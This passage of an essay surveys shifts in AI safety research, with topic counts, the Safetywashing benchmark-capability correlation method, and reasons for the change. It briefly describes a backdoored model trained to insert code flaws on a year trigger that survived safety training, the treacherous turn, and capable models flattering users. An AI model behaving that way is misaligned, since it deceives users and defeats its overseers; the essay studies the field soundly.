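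The review shows that much peer-reviewed work fits the name "AI safety", but it is weaker evidence of what the field's founders and their successors were doing. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data, so a search for the word was bound to find many papers on noise and outliers. The review also left out the forums where much of the early work on loss of control appeared, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Some of the founders' concerns do appear in the review's larger groups of papers. For example, the "lack of control" group includes papers on systems that develop goals their designers did not intend.

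The LessWrong count includes work up to mid-2026. Its 17 topics are grouped here into eight:

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences | 783 | 34% |
| Interpretability, or how models work inside | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring | 108 | 5% |
| Deception, control, and models trained to misbehave for study | 48 | 2% |
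| Agent foundations, the mathematics of idealized agents | 27 | 1% |
| Everything else, including policy | 84 | 4% |

*Whose Safety?* tracks changes over time for a somewhat different set of conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, agent foundations fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent of safety papers and interpretability from 56 to 33 percent, while work on attacks, defences and limits on what models can do rose from 18 to 60 percent. The 2020 figures are shaky because there were fewer than 50 safety papers that year. The percentages are consistent with a total of 34, 6 of them on agent foundations. If there were 1,000 safety papers in 2025, 0.6 percent would also be 6, so the number of agent foundations papers may have stayed the same while the rest of the field grew.

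*Whose Safety?* and the LessWrong count also differ on the early years. *Whose Safety?* has interpretability as the largest topic in 2020, while the LessWrong count has robustness to attacks ahead until 2023. There were so few papers then that the results depend heavily on where each count draws the line between topics.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, another 2026 post on LessWrong, lists 323 events in the field's history, including foundings, grants and papers. Philosophy, strategy and the theory of agents account for 67 percent of the events between 2005 and 2013 but 6 percent of those since 2024, while technical work on actual models rose to about 60 percent. The first period has only nine events, and recent years are easier to document, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

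### Do safety tests measure safety?

A paper can be about safety and still contribute little to it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether popular safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that give each model a score, measured anything besides general ability. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, the charity behind the 2023 statement on extinction, so the criticism came from people who took the founding worry seriously. Their method had four steps:

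1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of the 12 scores that best separated the models. It captured about 71 percent of the variation and served as each model's capability score.
3. They scored the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score meant a safer model.
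4. They measured how closely the order of the models on the safety benchmark matched their order on capability.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. For n models with no ties, if d is the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are exactly reversed. Here is an invented example with five models:

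| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test X | Rank on safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1 |

For test X the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A company could do well on test X just by training a more capable model. For test Y the squared differences add up to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, and the more capable models tend to be less safe.

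Like test X, around half of the real benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of everyday ethical judgment, 0.81 for a test of common misconceptions and 0.79 for a test of how well a chatbot satisfies users. Pairs of ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68, so these safety tests were largely measuring ability. Tests of social bias mostly had low correlations. Scores for resisting jailbreaks fell slightly as capability rose, and more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (ρ = −0.67).

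Ren and colleagues describe several incentives behind this. People tend to count anything from a well-known safety team as safety research, companies like to present better models as safer ones, and grant applicants describe ordinary work in the funder's terms.

The method can show that a test adds little to existing tests of ability, but not that the research using the test is useless. For example, oversight researchers use one of the benchmarks, a set of difficult science questions, to test whether a weak judge can get correct answers from a stronger model. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these questions followed capability (ρ = 0.78), as expected, since they measure scientific knowledge. A good oversight method could still help the judge, but Ren and colleagues respond that the evaluations in use did not separate that help from the model's knowledge.

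The 2024 results may also be out of date. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applies a similar check to newer tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. On tests of misaligned behaviour, the correlation with capability was −0.45 among 21 earlier models, but 0.07 among 19 newer ones and −0.16 for all 40 together. After allowing for capability, the developer accounted for between about a third and a little over half of the variation in safety ranks, depending on the type of test. These tests seem to pick up developers' choices, which is closer to what a safety test should do. But half of the 22 models scored on one set of jailbreak requests refused every request, so that test cannot show which of those models is safest.

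### Why the mix changed

One explanation is that researchers moved towards the work that machine-learning reviewers reward. If so, topics with a score to improve would grow while others stalled, and many newcomers would do much the same work as before under a new name. The counts fit this explanation fairly well. Agent foundations stalled, most of the growth came from outside the safety organizations, and in 2024 about half of the safety benchmarks tracked general ability.

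But people who did not need reviewers' approval changed direction too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization and the main center for agent foundations research, turned from research to communication and policy in 2024. Companies that hire people based on a preprint also put most of their effort into experiments.

A second explanation is that the work followed the arrival of systems that researchers could test. Theory about idealized agents had been attractive partly because there were no capable agents to experiment on. If this explanation is right, the change should have come suddenly, soon after capable chatbots appeared, and should also have occurred among people outside peer review. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, the first full year in which most authors could have planned their work after ChatGPT.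 Testable systems probably explain most of the timing. They do not explain why researchers chose benchmarks that any larger model would pass, a choice in which reviewers' and companies' preferences may have mattered more.

The most favourable account of what happened to AI safety's priorities is that researchers now directly study the worries that started the field. In 2014 Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to defy its makers, was a thought experiment. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that they had trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not that models would develop it on their own.

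Deception, oversight and control have grown from almost nothing but remain small topics, whereas they would be among the largest if this explanation accounted for most of the growth. Together with monitoring and tests for dangerous abilities, they make up 320 papers, or 14 percent of the total. The three conferences accepted 114 safety papers of every kind from 2019 to 2022, so the field's original concerns get far more attention than they used to, though most safety researchers work on something else.

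The 14 percent could be too high or too low. Ren and colleagues noticed that people increasingly used "scalable oversight" for methods that only make a model better at mathematics, which would inflate the figure. Much research on deception and control appears only as preprints or on company websites, which would lower it.

Control research helps separate the explanations because people can do it with today's chatbots. The LessWrong count includes only 9 control papers at the conferences, far fewer than we would expect if the arrival of testable systems were enough to get work published. Reviewers may dislike control research, or researchers may not bother to submit it. ICLR makes rejected submissions public, so someone could compare acceptance rates across safety topics to find out. The Hugging Face breach came too late to affect any of these counts, since researchers had submitted their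 papers for the summer conferences months earlier.
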